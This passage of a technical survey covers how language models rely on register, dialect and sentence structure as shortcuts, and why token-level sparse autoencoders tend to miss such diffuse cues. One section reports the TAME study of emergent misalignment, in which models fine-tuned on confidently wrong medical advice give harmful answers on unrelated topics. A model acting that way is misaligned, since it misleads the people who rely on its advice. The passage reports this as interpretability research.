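| Country or city | 0.915 | 0.337 | 0.650 | 0.381 |
| Formal or casual | 0.891 | 0.302 | 0.608 | 0.415 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 0.737 | 0.187 | 0.604 | 0.333 |

BERT therefore relied on register about as heavily as on some cues that occupy a single word or sentence. Damage from the rewriting is unlikely to explain the drop, because BERT did well on the normal test set, where the excited comments were formal, even though a formal rewrite might well make an excited comment sound less excited.

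Style also kept more influence than the word "honestly" when the researchers weakened the link in the training data. After they multiplied each probability by 0.6, the gap between the two emotion test sets shrank to 0.055 for "honestly", but only to 0.126 for register and 0.186 for author. Rewriting may have removed some of the evidence of emotion and made BERT rely more on style. This would also explain why its accuracy with the two authors was lower even on the normal test set.

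"Register" here includes several features. The instructions asked for complex sentences and professional language in the formal version, and for short, simple sentences and spoken words in the casual version. BERT could have relied on vocabulary, sentence structure, length or any mixture of them.

Larger models also relied on register. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and measured them by macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives each emotion equal weight. When they reversed the link between emotion and register, an irrelevant cue that ran throughout each comment, Llama 2 7B fell from 0.707 to 0.348, Llama 2 13B from 0.754 to 0.398 and Llama 3 8B from 0.735 to 0.421. Scores fell by at most 0.019 when they reversed the link between emotion and countries or cities, which appeared in an irrelevant sentence at the start of a comment.

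On the reviews, the register reversal barely changed the score of Llama 2 7B (0.648 to 0.618) but greatly lowered that of the newer Llama 3 8B (0.646 to 0.395), so newer models were not reliably more robust. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better training may make a model more sensitive to subtle features, including ones it should ignore. All three models are now old, so these figures may not hold for current ones.

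### Sentence structure

Sentence structure is another cue that does not depend on any single word. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied *syntactic templates*, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. In their standard example, a model that has linked the structure of "Where is Paris located?" to geography might still answer "France" when the question becomes "Where is Paris undefined?"

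Researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements about pairs such as a city and its country. Each kind of relation had its own template, with wording that gave no hint of the subject. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the statements correctly with the relation's usual template, and 93% when the researchers replaced important words with their opposites. With a template from another kind of relation, it completed only 40% correctly.

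But the model did not rely on the template alone. Accuracy fell to 13% when the researchers filled the familiar template with random words of the right parts of speech. The template seems to have helped only when the words in it made sense together.

Shaib and colleagues then tested models they had not trained. When judging the sentiment of short messages, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with reworded versions of templates that suited it and 0.48 with the others, while GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. The researchers say they could not confirm whether GPT-4o had trained on these templates. They also sorted the templates by whether the model had already answered correctly with them, which made some difference almost guaranteed, so the experiment with planted templates is better evidence.

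*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such cues make false answers harder to detect. Most of the paper concerns surnames that predict facts about invented people, but one experiment in an appendix tests style. The researchers trained small language models on biographies of these people and tied one question template to questions about profession. Without this link, a measure of how improbable the text was under the model separated made-up answers from true ones almost perfectly. As the link grew stronger, the measure became much less useful. In a related experiment, models that had learned to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did so less often, and their answers about familiar people became less accurate.

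Wang and colleagues call this a style correlation and give formality and emotional tone as other examples. But a fixed template is a much narrower cue than register, and a model might recognize it from two or three characteristic words.

### Dialect

Language models also rely on dialect, a cue of this kind that nobody planted. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave twelve models, including GPT-4, short texts in African American English and in standardized American English. They then compared what the models predicted about the speakers. The prompts never mentioned race. In one version, the paired texts had the same meaning, with "I be so happy" in one and "I am so happy" in the other.

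The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid". Overall, these associations were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans recorded in experiments with people. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty for them more often in a hypothetical murder trial. Yet when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the models' descriptions were much more positive. The strongest associations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were then all positive, though they had all been negative when only the dialect identified the group.

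Because the wording changed while the meaning stayed the same, this is direct evidence of reliance on dialect. Hofmann and colleagues also tested eight features of the dialect separately, including the word "finna" (for something about to happen), "ain't", and the spelling "-in" for "-ing". Every feature produced some stereotyping, and texts with more of these features produced more of it, so dialect is at least partly a cumulative cue.

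Two of the eight features are omissions, though. Speakers may leave out "is" or "are", or the final "s" of a verb such as "walks". An attribution method scores tokens that are in the text, such as "finna", so it has no token to score for a missing "is".

Hofmann and colleagues ran the same tests with Appalachian English, other dialects and texts containing errors, and found that a general bias in the models against dialects or errors could not account for the results.

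Later studies have extended the finding. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, examined judgments about housing and added two varieties, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They found bias linked to both race and a variety's prestige. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports more bias when a model compares texts in different dialects directly, but notes that it measured stereotypes, not the decisions that might follow from them. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, answered differently depending on whether a prompt stated the user's identity or only implied it through dialect.

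Training may reinforce the bias. *Reward models* score a language model's answers during training, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested reward models on African American Language. According to Haq and Saldías's summary, the reward models were on average 4% less accurate on these texts and often scored the standard English version higher.

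### Content that passes for style

Register and topic usually go together in ordinary data, so a model can appear to use style when it actually uses content. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured this with English translations of the Bible, where the same passage exists in several styles. They trained RoBERTa classifiers to recognize the translation and varied how many passages the translations had in common. Their measure of overlap is

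α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

Here C is the passage and S is the translation. H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, and I(C; S) is how much knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. The value of α is 0 when each passage occurs in only one translation, since knowing the passage then identifies the translation, and 1 when every passage occurs in all of them and knowing it doesn't help. For two translations that share 40% of their passages, α is 0.4.

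A classifier trained to distinguish two translations with no shared passages scored 94.9% on similar data, but only 55.3% when both translations contained the same passages, where guessing would score 50%. A classifier trained with complete overlap scored between 85.9% and 88.6% at every level of overlap. Style was therefore sufficient for about 87% accuracy, but the first classifier had learned very little of it because it could tell the translations apart by content.

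This limits what one can infer from the planted shortcuts. A model that can learn a register shortcut may not do so if topic predicts the label equally well. For the same reason, comparing formal and casual texts from different sources can end up comparing their topics. Hofmann and colleagues avoided this problem in the version of their experiment that kept the meaning the same.

### Explanations for planted words

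In text, attribution methods have succeeded most clearly with cues of one or two words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted invented words into film reviews and online comments and made these words determine the label. In the simplest case, a single word determined the label. In the second, the word counted only if another invented word was also present. In the third, two words were always present and their order determined the label.

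The researchers confirmed that their models relied on the planted words. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, every one of these models scored above 99%, while models trained without it scored 50%. The researchers then measured what proportion of the planted words each attribution method ranked at the top, counting the first word for the single-word cue and the first two for the others. The table gives this proportion for BERT on long film reviews.

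| Method | One word | Word plus context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The integrated gradients figures use a mask token as the baseline, and the LIME figures use the most thorough setting. Every method did worse when the cue was spread over two words instead of one. The choice of method mattered even more, and no method was best for every model. Gradient size, which ignores whether a word counts for or against the label, worked very well for BERT, but with an LSTM, an older type of network, it found only about half of the planted words when there were two.

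Bastings and colleagues deliberately used words as cues because attribution methods assign weights to tokens and so suit cues made of tokens. They doubted that a person could recognize even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words, and they cited earlier work suggesting that attribution methods may be insufficient for cues beyond the level of words.

Their measure would not work for register, because register is spread across the whole text. A region's share of the attribution is uninformative for the same reason when a cue covers the whole image.

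### Articles throughout a review

An experiment in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* uses a cue that is closer to register because it is spread over the whole text. As with the bird photographs, the researchers scrambled the labels, this time on 12,000 beer reviews. They then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A classifier trained on these reviews reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have relied on the articles.

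The classifier contained an *attention* layer, which gives each word a weight and combines the words in proportion to those weights. People often treat the weights as a measure of importance. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than an even distribution would give them. Their share of the attention averaged 10.3% over eleven training runs.

The weights were not necessarily wrong. An earlier layer had already passed information between neighbouring words, so information about an article could have reached the attention layer through the word next to it. But a person who looked at the weights would not have suspected that the articles mattered.

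*Rationale models* did much better. One part of a rationale model selects some of the words, and the other classifies the text using only those words. The researchers trained two types to select between 7% and 15% of each review. With one exception, the models picked out the articles almost perfectly. The exception, trained to select 7%, tended to choose the first few words of a review, though these still included some articles.

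In a second test, the articles in one half of each review were all "a" or all "the" depending on the label. The articles in the other half were also all the same, with the word chosen at random. The rationale models still selected almost only articles, but they included some from the irrelevant half and missed some from the relevant half. A reader would correctly suspect the articles but could be wrong about which ones mattered.

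The success with articles probably would not extend to register. A rationale model can classify a review from any single article, but one slightly formal word is weak evidence of a text's register. A rationale model is also a new classifier, trained to make its selections, so it cannot explain an existing one.

Zhou and colleagues tested A2R, a rationale model that selects whole sentences, on the emotion data with two kinds of cue. The country or city cue barely affected its accuracy, which was 0.641 on the normal test set and 0.632 on the reversed one, presumably because the model could leave out the sentence that contained the cue. With the register cue, which was present in every sentence and so could not be avoided by leaving one out, accuracy fell from 0.675 to 0.259.

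The accuracy of another rationale model, which tries to select words that cause the label, fell only from 0.745 to 0.641. Selecting parts of a text can therefore reduce reliance on register in some cases. Accuracy does not show whether a person could discover the register shortcut by reading the selected words.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published a direct test in which researchers plant a register shortcut, confirm that a model relies on it, and check whether attribution scores reveal it. This is a large gap because the case against using attribution to detect register rests mostly on arithmetic and on analogies with images.

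Zhou and colleagues calculated SHAP scores for 100 reviews, but only for cues that consist of particular words. In BERT, "honestly" had an average score of 1.579 towards the highest rating. The 15 similar phrases averaged 0.332 per token. A country name scored 0.193, and a city name −0.111. All other tokens averaged close to zero.

These scores did not match the cues' effects on accuracy. Reversing the link with "honestly" lowered BERT's accuracy on the reviews by 0.270, and reversing the link with countries and cities lowered it by 0.269, yet a country's score was about one eighth of the score for "honestly". Part of the difference is probably because hiding "honestly" makes a review look like a low-rated one, while hiding a country only makes it look incomplete. Averaging over the pieces of longer names may also have lowered the score. Even so, ranking the cues by score would have badly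 underestimated the effect of country names, even though these are localized cues.

*StyLEx* (2022) explains style classifiers using words that people have marked as stylistic. These classifiers are meant to recognize style, so style isn't a shortcut for them. An explanation that matches people's choices is plausible, but the classifier may use other words.

Such markings could still help with the missing experiment. Researchers could train one classifier on data where register predicts the label and another on data where both registers are equally common in every class, then compare the total scores of the marked words. Without the second classifier, high scores for slang might mean only that slang is conspicuous, as the watermarks were in the image experiments. The marked words would still not capture sentence length and structure.

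### A register of certainty

The best evidence that scores for individual tokens can reveal a register comes from a method that scores training data. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave harmfully on unrelated topics. Their examples were 6,849 medical questions answered with fluent but incorrect advice. They looked for which of the 409,330 tokens in the answers contributed most to the change in behaviour.

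They scored each token by how much more likely it became after fine-tuning:

score of token i = log p₁(yᵢ) − log p₀(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the token, and p₀ and p₁ are its probabilities in the original and fine-tuned models, given the question and the answer up to that point. In a version of Llama 3.1, the 5% of tokens with the highest scores accounted for 32% of the sum of all positive scores.

The highest-scoring tokens included words such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", along with generalizations such as "usually" and words that play down a risk, such as "minimal" and "unnecessary". Medical terms were rare. Masud and Parvez describe this pattern as a register of unwarranted certainty. Words on their list for this register made up 5.3% of the tokens but 12.9% of the score among the top 1%, or 2.4 times their share. In a Qwen 2.5 model, the ratio was 2.6.

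Rare words might rank highly simply because a token that starts out improbable has more room to become likely. To control for this, the researchers divided the tokens into five groups by how surprising the original model found them. Within each group, they compared the register's share of the top-scoring tokens with its share of all tokens. The register was still overrepresented in Llama, with a median ratio of 1.86 across the groups, but in Qwen the median fell to 1.10. When they instead adjusted for differences between whole answers, the median was 1.49 in Llama and 0.77 in Qwen, where the register was now slightly underrepresented.

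To test whether the scores identified tokens that mattered, they also fine-tuned smaller models on the same answers but stopped them from learning to predict the top-scoring 40% of tokens. In the Llama model, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 8.6% to 0.4%. Excluding a random 40% left it at 8.0%. For Qwen, the rate was 4.5% with normal fine-tuning, 0.1% without the top-scoring tokens and 6.4% without a random 40%.

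This is good evidence that the top-scoring tokens matter, but much weaker evidence that the register is what matters. The register makes up 5.3% of all tokens, so it can account for at most about 13% of the excluded tokens. The top-scoring tokens were also harder to predict than average, so excluding them removed more of the training signal than excluding the same number at random. A fairer comparison would exclude only the register words, or random tokens that were equally hard to predict. Masud and Parvez call the study preliminary, and note that they trained each model only once and that their word list is coarse and overlaps with common function words.

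Unlike attribution on a single input, TAME measures what fine-tuning made the model more likely to write. Calculating its scores requires the training data and the model from both before and after fine-tuning. In a single answer, a high score for "completely" would seem to be about that word alone. The researchers found the pattern only because they could rank hundreds of thousands of tokens and see that many of the highest-scoring ones expressed confidence.

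Pooling the scores also created a risk. Before the control for rare words, the pattern was slightly stronger in Qwen than in Llama, so an investigator who stopped there would have been equally confident in the result for both models.

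## Why sparse autoencoders trained on single tokens favour local features

Most sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn from one token at a time, which makes them less likely to represent register as a single feature that stays active throughout a casual text.

### What the training rewards

At each token, a language model computes a list of activations, x. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that several of these studies use, the list has 2,304 numbers. A *token-level SAE* converts it into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

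f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the *encoder*, where σ sets negative values to zero, and the second is the *decoder*. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant.

Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most features inactive. One way to do this is to add a penalty on the strengths:

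loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fⱼ

Another way to enforce sparsity is to keep only the k strongest features. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, allowed an average of 20 active features per token out of about 16,000. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, allowed 128 out of 65,536.

Training calculates the error separately at each token and averages the results. Only a few features can be active at each token, and training favours those that reduce the error at that token. It doesn't give a feature any additional reward for also describing the previous hundred tokens.

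### Twenty slots for twenty-one directions

Suppose the activation at some token is a sum of 21 directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others:

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a₂₁d₂₁

The *energy* of direction j at this token is aⱼ². If the SAE leaves out some directions, the squared error is the sum of their energies. If it can keep only k directions, it minimises the error by keeping the k with the most energy.

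Suppose one direction represents casual register and has an energy of 1 at each of the 200 tokens in a review. Each token also has 20 directions specific to it, such as the word's identity or part of speech, with energies from 2 to 5. The SAE can keep only 20 directions per token. Keeping the 20 token-specific directions leaves an error of 1, while keeping register means dropping one of them, which leaves an error of at least 2. The SAE therefore minimises its error by dropping register at all 200 tokens.

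Over the whole review, register has a total energy of 200, while a direction that appears at only one token has at most 5. But the loss is also summed over tokens, so dropping register everywhere raises it by 200, while keeping register everywhere raises it by at least 400.

The usual quality measures would not reveal the loss. If the token-specific energies average 3.5, they total 70 at each token, so the SAE reproduces 70/71 of the energy, or 98.6%. The missing 1.4% may still have a large effect on the language model's output, because squared error measures only the energy lost along a direction.

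If the SAE instead encoded the average activation over the review, register's energy would stay at 1, while that of most token-specific directions would fall nearly to zero. SAEs trained on longer stretches of text use this idea.

### What the example assumes

The energies are invented. If register had an energy of 3, it would get a slot wherever at least one of the other directions was weaker.

The example also assumes that every token has 20 stronger directions. At a token with only 15, register would get a slot, so a register feature might switch on and off through a text whose register never changes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports a similar pattern in practice, with conceptual features in token-level SAEs commonly firing at scattered positions instead of varying smoothly. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse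 Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar effect in video. The average correlation between a feature's values in consecutive frames fell from 0.435 in the original activations to 0.277 after a standard SAE had encoded them.

When a penalty replaces the hard limit and the directions are at right angles, the best strength for each direction no longer depends on the others. For direction j it is aⱼ − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. Register, with a = 1, stays active as long as λ is below 2, while the weakest token-specific direction, with a = √2, stays active until λ reaches about 2.83. A penalty between these values removes only register. The threshold still applies to each token separately, so a direction that persists for 200 tokens has to exceed the same threshold as one that appears once.

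The assumption of right angles matters most. A real SAE learns its own directions, and a single direction can combine several things. Suppose "gonna" appears only in casual texts and its own direction has an energy of 3. The SAE can learn one feature that points partly towards "gonna" and partly towards casual register, which captures 3 + 1 = 4 units of energy with one slot. For a word that appears in both registers, such as "the", the SAE could learn one feature for "the" in casual text and another for "the" in formal text. This is efficient because slots are scarce but the dictionary is large.

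In that case the reconstruction preserves register, but no single feature represents it. Instead, register is spread across thousands of word features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* describes a general version of this problem, in which specific features absorb high-level concepts. The paper proposes nesting the dictionary, so that a small group of features must reconstruct the activations without the rest. This greatly reduced absorption. But the small group still has to reconstruct individual tokens, and when Bhalla and colleagues plotted the features of a Matryoshka SAE, tokens clustered clearly by part of speech and hardly at all by topic.

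### Common words take up much of the dictionary

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, examined a public SAE for GPT-2 small. They estimated that 35% to 45% of its features reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. They argue that this happens because the last few tokens alone produce nearly the same activations as the whole text, and because some short sequences are millions of times more frequent in the training data than others. An SAE can therefore remove much of its reconstruction error by memorizing common sequences.

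The blog post *Tokenized SAEs infusing per token biases* reports that the last few tokens approximate the activations with low squared error, but that the model predicts much worse from these approximations than from the original activations. The earlier text's contribution is therefore small in squared error, which the SAE is trained to reduce, but it still matters for the model's predictions.

Dooms and Wilhelm gave their SAE a lookup table with a ready-made reconstruction for each token, so the features no longer had to supply it. They rated 20 features from each SAE for complexity, from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning). In SAEs that limit the number of active features, the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 with the table, though they warn that the sample is small.

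Word features are also common in newer models. In a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Bhalla and colleagues found more than fifty features whose descriptions mention the word "the". Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 features at random from a token-level SAE for Qwen3.5-9B and classed only 17.2% as high-level. To qualify, at least six of ten texts that strongly activated a feature had to share a concept, and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could be enough to explain the feature. Some register features might fail this test, since contractions and slang are surface patterns, but so would many features unrelated to register.

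### A hidden assumption of independence

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express the problem in terms of probability. Minimizing the SAE loss is equivalent to finding the most probable feature strengths, given the activations and some prior belief about which strengths are likely. The reconstruction error measures how well the strengths fit the activations, and the sparsity penalty R encodes the prior. Because the penalties at the T tokens add up, the prior probabilities multiply:

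P(f₁, …, f_T) ∝ exp(−λR(f₁)) × … × exp(−λR(f_T))

This is the formula for independent draws from one distribution. Under this prior, a hundred casual tokens in a row do not make the next any more likely to be casual, and the number of active concepts stays about the same throughout a text.

Lubana and colleagues tested both assumptions on activations from two language models. They estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position and found that the number rises steadily through a text. They also found that a combination of the activations at the 500 preceding tokens could explain up to 80% of an activation's variance. Most of this is not due to chance, since 500 random directions would explain about 22% of the variance in a space with 2,304 dimensions.

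An SAE whose prior assumes independence across tokens can still learn persistent features, because a direction that is strong enough at every token will activate its feature at every token. Lubana and colleagues' argument is strongest when the limit on active features is too tight. They prove that if activations vary locally in at least as many dimensions as the number of features allowed to be active, an SAE with low error must represent some neighbouring activations with different sets of features.

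*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that the activations contain the persistent information even when the SAE does not model it. After an ordinary SAE feature fires, the signal along its direction tends to continue through later tokens, in a way that depends on the continuity of the whole document. An investigator could therefore measure the activations along a feature's direction at every token, including those where the SAE gives the feature a strength of zero.

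### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis. It splits each activation into two parts:

xₜ = predictable part + novel part

An attention layer estimates the predictable part of each activation from earlier activations, and an ordinary SAE then encodes the remainder. The limit on active features applies only to this remainder, so a persistent direction does not have to count towards it.

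To test the split, they used a Fourier transform to divide the activations over a text into slowly and quickly changing halves of equal energy. They then compared the relationships among tokens in each half with those in each method's output, using a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Similarity to slow half | Similarity to fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs (three types) | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
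| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Standard SAEs favour the fast half but keep some of the slow half. This fits the weak form of the claim better than the strong one.

The result closest to register comes from conversations between users and an AI assistant. When Lubana and colleagues plotted the tokens from these conversations in two dimensions, only the predictable part clearly separated the user's words from the assistant's. With the standard SAEs, the path of a single conversation zigzagged across the plot.

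However, the predictable part is hard to interpret. Any number of its features can be active at once, and it combines everything that persists, including topic, speaker and probably register. The researchers demonstrated automatic labelling only for the novel part, where one feature responded to slang. Temporal Feature Analysis may therefore preserve register without making it identifiable. The method also worked less well in a late layer of a Llama model, and the researchers suggested that the assumptions behind ordinary SAEs may suit late layers.

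### Rewarding features that persist

Bhalla and colleagues keep the sparse features and change the loss. Their Temporal SAE reserves 20% of its features for high-level information. These features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the other 80% help reconstruct the rest. (The conference abstract of *Priors in time* also uses the name "Temporal SAE", but for a different method.)

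An extra term in the loss applies only to the high-level features. Let zₜ be their strengths at token t of one text, and let s be the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for lists that share no active features. The main part of the term is

−log [ exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁) / Σⱼ exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾) ]

where the sum covers every text j in the training batch, including the same one. The term is small when the high-level features at a token resemble those at the previous token of the same text and differ from those in other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the SAE could satisfy it by giving every token the same features.

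In the earlier example, this term would reward a register feature for staying active. But the comparison between texts may favour topic over register. If half the texts in a batch are casual, a feature for casual register does not distinguish one casual text from the others. A feature for plant biology is more useful for telling texts apart because few of them share that topic.

To see what the features contain, Bhalla and colleagues trained probes on tokens from exam questions to predict the question's subject (meaning), which question the token came from (context) and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did significantly better than standard and Matryoshka SAEs on meaning and context, with little or no loss on part of speech. The pattern was the same on two other datasets. The table shows how changes to the design affected the accuracy of probes using five features in Pythia-160m,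 a small model.

| Change to the Temporal SAE | Meaning | Context | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random earlier token, not the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Make 50% of features high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Make 10% of features high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Reward similarity without comparing texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The first two changes improved accuracy on context but reduced it on part of speech, which suggests that local and broad information compete for space. The last row shows that the comparison between texts accounts for much of the benefit. Reconstruction was only slightly worse. On Gemma 2 2B, the Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for a standard SAE.

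None of the three probes tested register. Bhalla and colleagues came closer in a case study comparing the responses that human raters chose and rejected in a dataset for training AI assistants to be harmless. Besides features for crime and violence, the Temporal SAE features more active in rejected responses included "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases". When the researchers read the examples, they found that the rejected responses were longer, averaging 49 tokens against 38. Raters had often chosen a short, irrelevant reply over a long, harmful one. The Temporal SAE helped reveal a diffuse cue, response length, though its labels pointed to formal register. By contrast, a Matryoshka SAE highlighted features such as "specific bicycle components".

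### Token-level features that follow whole passages

The SAE loss does not require local features. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) derives the loss from a topic model and uses SAEs to find themes in collections of texts and images. It applies SAEs to embeddings rather than to the activations at successive tokens, so its results support the idea that the locality comes from the SAE's training data.

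Token-level SAEs also have some broad features. *ContextBench* (2025) classed only 87 of 205 features from two public collections as local, but it selected the features by hand, so these counts do not show how common broad features are.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides stronger evidence that token-level features can capture style. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues ran documents through existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, recorded each feature's highest strength in each document, and trained a simple classifier on these values to recognize AI-written text. On test data unlike the training data, the classifier scored 88.9 out of 100 on a measure of precision and recall, compared with 75.2 for a version of Gemma fine-tuned for the task and 72.0 for a classifier based on standard measures of style.

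That classifier may not have used broad features, though, since its most influential features responded to things like HTML code and software licences. In detectors of AI-written peer reviews, which used SAEs adapted to the task, the strongest features included the word "thorough" and double colons after bold headings. Human reviews contained more sentences beginning with "I" and more uses of "seem". The detectors combined these local markers of style, an approach that suits cumulative cues better than it suits whole-input statistics.

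Features that are active on a large share of tokens are better candidates for representing whole-input statistics. These *dense features* reflect something in the model's activations, though many researchers have suspected that they are accidents of training, and some have added penalties to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* for features active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions of the dense features from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, and it learned hardly any dense features. When they removed the directions of an equal number of other features instead, dense features still appeared.

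Sun and colleagues found that some dense features track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, and that others help control how certain the model is about the next token. Dense features often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. This makes sense because a feature's strength cannot be negative, so representing both ends of a scale takes two features. A scale from casual to formal could be represented this way, but the researchers do not report one. They explained fewer than half of the dense features, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

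One group of features stays active over long stretches of text, and the active member of a pair often switches when the topic changes. The same pair seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test such interpretations, Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one member of a pair and asked another language model which member's examples the output resembled. For the eleven pairs that worked best, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These features seem to carry real information about a passage, but their meaning may depend on the passage.

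### How labelling can hide a broad feature

Even if an SAE learns a register feature, an investigator may not recognize it, because feature labels usually come from short examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) ranks texts by a feature's highest strength at any token and keeps up to 12 examples. Each example extends at most 18 tokens on either side of the strongest token. The method gives that token a special mark and also marks other tokens that reach at least 60% of its strength.

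Suppose a feature for casual register has a strength of 1 at 199 tokens of a review and 2 at the word "gonna". The threshold for marking a token is 1.2, so only "gonna" is marked, although it supplies 2 of the 201 units of total strength. If the other examples look similar, the obvious label is "the word gonna". With a peak of 1.5, the threshold would be 0.9 and the whole excerpt would be marked, making register much easier to notice. A small difference at one token can therefore change the label.

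Ranking texts by a feature's highest activation adds to the problem because it selects texts with unusual peaks. Dugan and colleagues partly avoid this by sampling documents from across a feature's range, including documents where it is inactive, and by marking every token above 10% of the feature's maximum. But they still shorten each document to an excerpt around its strongest token. They also warn that labels often omit the conditions under which a feature responds. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and the data contain no other uses of "Tom", the label will probably mention only "Tom". Similarly, in a collection of casual reviews, a feature for "really" in casual text could be labelled "the word really".

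Discarding features with poor labels can remove broad features. Dugan and colleagues used a language model to predict each feature's strength in new documents from its label, and discarded those whose labels gave poor predictions. With the unmodified SAEs, this lowered the classifier's score from 88.9 to 80.9, so the discarded features contained useful information that their labels did not capture. Some may have been broad features with narrow labels, but the study does not show this. When the researchers first adapted the SAEs to the kind of text in the task, the same filter left the score at 92.2.

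A search for features that are present in one set of texts and absent from another can fail for a similar reason. *IRDS* (2026) compared two sets of 200 training examples for a language model and picked the 20 features whose average strength differed most. All 20 fired at least once in each of the 400 examples. These features differed between the sets only in strength, so an investigator who recorded only whether each one fired would have found no difference.

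## Sparse autoencoders trained on longer stretches of text

A token-level SAE tends to drop register because its signal is weaker than that of the current word's details. A *span-level SAE* encodes the average of a language model's activations over a stretch of text. Averaging preserves a register that stays constant across the span while weakening details that change from token to token.

### What averaging keeps

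Suppose the activation at token t is a steady part r plus a part uₜ that is specific to the token. Over n tokens, the average activation is

x̄ = r + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

If the token-specific parts are independent and have mean zero and average energy E, the expected energy of the second term is E/n, while the energy of the steady part is unchanged.

In the earlier example of a 200-token casual review, register had an energy of 1 at each token, compared with about 70 for the token-specific directions. Averaging over the 200 tokens leaves register's energy at 1 but reduces the token-specific total to 70/200 = 0.35, so register's share rises from 1.4% to 1/1.35, or 74%. The remaining 0.35 is also spread over thousands of directions, each too weak to displace register from the active features.

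In real text, words recur, so averaging weakens their directions less. A direction with an energy of 4 has a strength of 2. If it appears at half the tokens, its strength in the average is 1, so its energy is also 1, the same as register's. An SAE trained on averages can therefore still learn features for common words and punctuation. These features are useful for cumulative cues, since the frequency of contractions, for example, is evidence of register. But topic, language and layout also persist through a text, so averaging gives register no advantage over them.

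Averaging also discards order. In the smoothness model described earlier, a run of +1s followed by an equal run of −1s has the same average as an alternating pattern, although only the first is smooth. A span-level SAE can detect such a property only if the language model has already compared neighbouring tokens and recorded the result in its activations.

In signal processing, averaging is a *low-pass filter*, like the blurring of images described earlier but applied along a text. Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, treated each neuron's values over a text as a sum of cosine waves:

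weight of wave k = Σₜ xₜ cos[π(t + ½)k/N], with t running from 0 to N − 1

For k = 0 the cosine is always 1, so the weight is N times the average. The researchers filtered the activations of the language model BERT to keep one band of waves at a time, then trained classifiers on the result. The slowest band, which included the average, was the best for identifying a document's topic and did much better than the unfiltered activations. The fastest band was the best of the bands for identifying parts of speech, but slightly worse than the unfiltered activations. The researchers did not test register, but it should behave more like topic if it stays the same throughout a document.

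The activations have to be averaged across tokens before the SAE encodes them. If a token-level SAE drops register at every token of a 200-token passage, summing its features afterwards cannot recover it.

### One set of features per turn

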